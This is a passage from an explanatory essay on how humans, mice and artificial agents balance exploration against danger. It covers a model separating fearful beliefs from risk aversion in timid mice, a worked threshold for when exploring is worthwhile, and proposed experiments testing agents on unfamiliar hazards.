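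Participants usually chose the table they knew less about. But when their overall uncertainty about the two tables was very high, as it was for about a fifth of choices, they chose the one they knew better. No card could do any harm, though an observer who saw only these choices might think the participants were afraid.

The researchers think people avoided uncertainty to save mental effort. Their evidence is indirect and comes partly from a related habit of returning to the last table chosen, which made decisions faster. People who avoided uncertainty tended to be good learners, probably because they also sought it most strongly the rest of the time. After accounting for that, the researchers found that people who avoided uncertainty more had worse test results.

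The threat of loss can make people explore more. In *Rate and noise in human amygdala drive increased exploration in aversive learning*, Reitich-Stolero, Aberg and colleagues (2025) recorded single neurons while people learned to gain points in some trials and avoid losing them in others. Participants explored more in the loss trials. According to the Weizmann Institute, they chose between two shapes, one with a high chance of gain or loss and the other with a low chance, and in loss trials they sometimes passed over the better shape and kept searching.

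This complicates the idea that danger makes people hold back, but losing a point isn't an irreversible mistake. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, one bad result ended the round, whereas these participants could lose points and continue. They also seem to have been unable to decline both shapes. Under those conditions, it can make sense to keep looking for something better. The extra exploration may not have been entirely deliberate, though, since Reitich-Stolero and colleagues found that noisier activity in amygdala neurons contributed to it.

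Fear could still be useful if it had more influence in some situations than in others. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) describes simulated agents with a separate fear system that affects their choices to a degree that depends on uncertainty. The agents learned safely without losing much efficiency, and the same model matched people's choices and reaction times in a simple virtual-reality experiment.

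### Why timid mice stay timid

A new object might be useful to a mouse, or it might expose the mouse to a predator. In an experiment that Akiti and colleagues published in 2022, 26 mice could approach a harmless new object whenever they liked. All of them began cautiously, keeping their tails behind them as they faced it. Twelve "brave" mice later approached confidently, with their tails exposed, often at first and then less often. Five "intermediate" mice also began to approach confidently, but they did not do so less often over time. The other nine, the "timid" mice, never approached confidently.

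Neuroscientists later built a model of the mice's behaviour from these elements:

- **A hazard prior** is the mouse's initial belief about how likely a predator is to detect it. The danger grows with each moment at the object and resets when the mouse leaves.
- **An exploration bonus** draws the mouse towards the object. The bonus shrinks as the mouse investigates without finding a reward, and slowly recovers while the mouse is away.
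- **Risk aversion** makes the mouse judge a plan by the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them.

The mouse approaches when the bonus outweighs the danger. A confident approach uses up the bonus faster, because the mouse can attend more closely to the object, but it leaves the mouse less able to escape.

The model divides each visit into steps. If θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are the extra risks the mouse expects at the second, third and fourth steps, the danger by the fourth is

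1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)(1 − θ₄)

Suppose the risks θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ at the second, third and fourth steps are 10%, 20% and 30%. The total danger is then 10% by the second step and about 50% by the fourth. If the mouse concludes from many two-step visits that θ₂ is only 2%, its estimate of the danger by the fourth step falls only to 45%. A mouse that always leaves early therefore learns that short visits are safe but learns very little about long ones.

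How firmly the mouse holds its belief also matters. Suppose two mice expect a 20% risk at some step, but one belief is weighted as if it came from 5 earlier visits and the other as if it came from 100. After 10 uneventful visits that reach this step, the estimates fall to 7% and 18%. The model's brave mice have flexible beliefs, like the first mouse. They begin with short, cautious visits, find nothing wrong, and go on to longer and more confident ones.

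The timid mice have firmer beliefs and expect the danger to rise steeply. Their exploration bonus runs down before their beliefs have changed much, so they visit less often. The bonus recovers enough to bring them back now and then, but these visits are too short to reveal that longer ones are safe. Like the agent on the bridge, they avoid the experience that would correct their beliefs. *Safety out of control*, a review of how the brain handles threats, notes that too little exploration can leave an animal's beliefs persistently wrong.

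The model predicts that even the timid mice would eventually approach the object with confidence, because every visit is uneventful. That could take a very long time, and the experiment ended too soon to test the prediction. Experience with the object seemed to help. Of nine other mice that already knew the object but met it in a new setting, eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse.

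We can't tell from the data whether a timid mouse overestimates the danger or is just less willing to accept it. Suppose a safe visit is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −10. A mouse that puts the chance of capture at 5% and considers only the worst fifth of outcomes values a visit at −1.75. A mouse that considers all outcomes but puts the chance at 25% gives a visit the same value, so both stay away.

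The modellers could reproduce the full range of behaviour about equally well by giving every mouse a neutral attitude to risk and varying only the hazard priors, but not by varying risk aversion alone. Fearful beliefs are therefore enough to explain how these mice behaved, though the mice may also have been averse to risk.

The distinction matters for treating excessive caution, because evidence can correct a mistaken belief but may not change an attitude to risk. If both mice in the example learned that the real chance of capture was 5%, the mouse that had overestimated this chance would value a visit at 0.45 and approach, while the risk-averse mouse would still value a visit at −1.75.

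### Missed dangers and false alarms

The timid mice look mistaken only because the experimenters knew that the object was harmless. Suppose one new object in a hundred hid a predator that killed every mouse that approached confidently. A mouse that approached 50 new objects this way would have a 61% chance of surviving. A timid mouse would be safe from those predators, though it might miss a lot of food.

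How much suspicion should be enough to keep an agent away? Let G be what it gains by exploring a harmless place and L what it loses in a dangerous one. Exploring is worthwhile on average only if the chance of danger is below

G / (G + L)

For the rover that could lose 500 points on route B, this limit was about 9%. If the worst outcome were a repair that lost 50 points, the limit would be about 50%. Accuracy counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad, which they aren't for most robots, so we can tell little about the safety of Entezami and colleagues' classifier from its 92% accuracy.

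False alarms, like underestimated rewards, tend to go uncorrected. An agent can avoid hundreds of harmless places it could have used and still have no accidents, so designers who count only accidents would not notice the mistake.

An agent can reduce both errors with small tests, such as driving a metre onto unfamiliar sand and checking whether the wheels slip. The mice's short, cautious visits serve the same purpose. But these tests help only if the danger increases gradually or gives some early sign. The rover can detect slowly deepening sand in time, but a thin crust over a deep hole may seem firm until it breaks. The agent needs to have learned about sudden dangers like this in some other way.

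### Testing agents on unfamiliar dangers

In all four machine experiments, the designers supplied much of the knowledge of danger. Roderick and colleagues gave their agent a correct measure of similarity. Entezami and colleagues used the same kind of obstacle for both practice and testing. Mitta and colleagues let their agent see which nearby cells were dangerous, and Gallego's warnings came from the hidden score that defined the danger. These experiments show that agents can use such knowledge well, but not that they can recognise a danger their designers never thought of.

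A more demanding test would train agents on some kinds of hazard and then confront them with others. An agent that had practised with rocks and moving obstacles might meet ice, together with harmless surfaces that looked just as strange. Each run would end permanently at the first serious mistake, and the researchers would count both the dangers entered and the harmless places avoided. They would also test an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar, for comparison. If the trained agents explored much more than this cautious agent without more accidents, they would have learned something general about danger. Otherwise, agents facing new hazards would still need a mentor or a safe fallback.

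In studies with people, researchers could keep the size of a loss the same and vary only whether the round continues afterwards. If participants explored more when they could continue and less when they couldn't, that would reconcile the results of Schulz and colleagues with those of Reitich-Stolero and colleagues. If they explored more in both cases, the threat of loss would seem to drive exploration even when a loss could end the round.

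Researchers could first keep timid mice near a harmless object long enough for them to learn that it is safe. The model predicts that this would make the mice approach confidently sooner. The researchers could then teach the same mice that another object carries a small but real risk, such as an occasional puff of air. Mice that had overestimated the danger should approach the second object once they learn how small the risk is, while risk-averse mice should continue to stay away.
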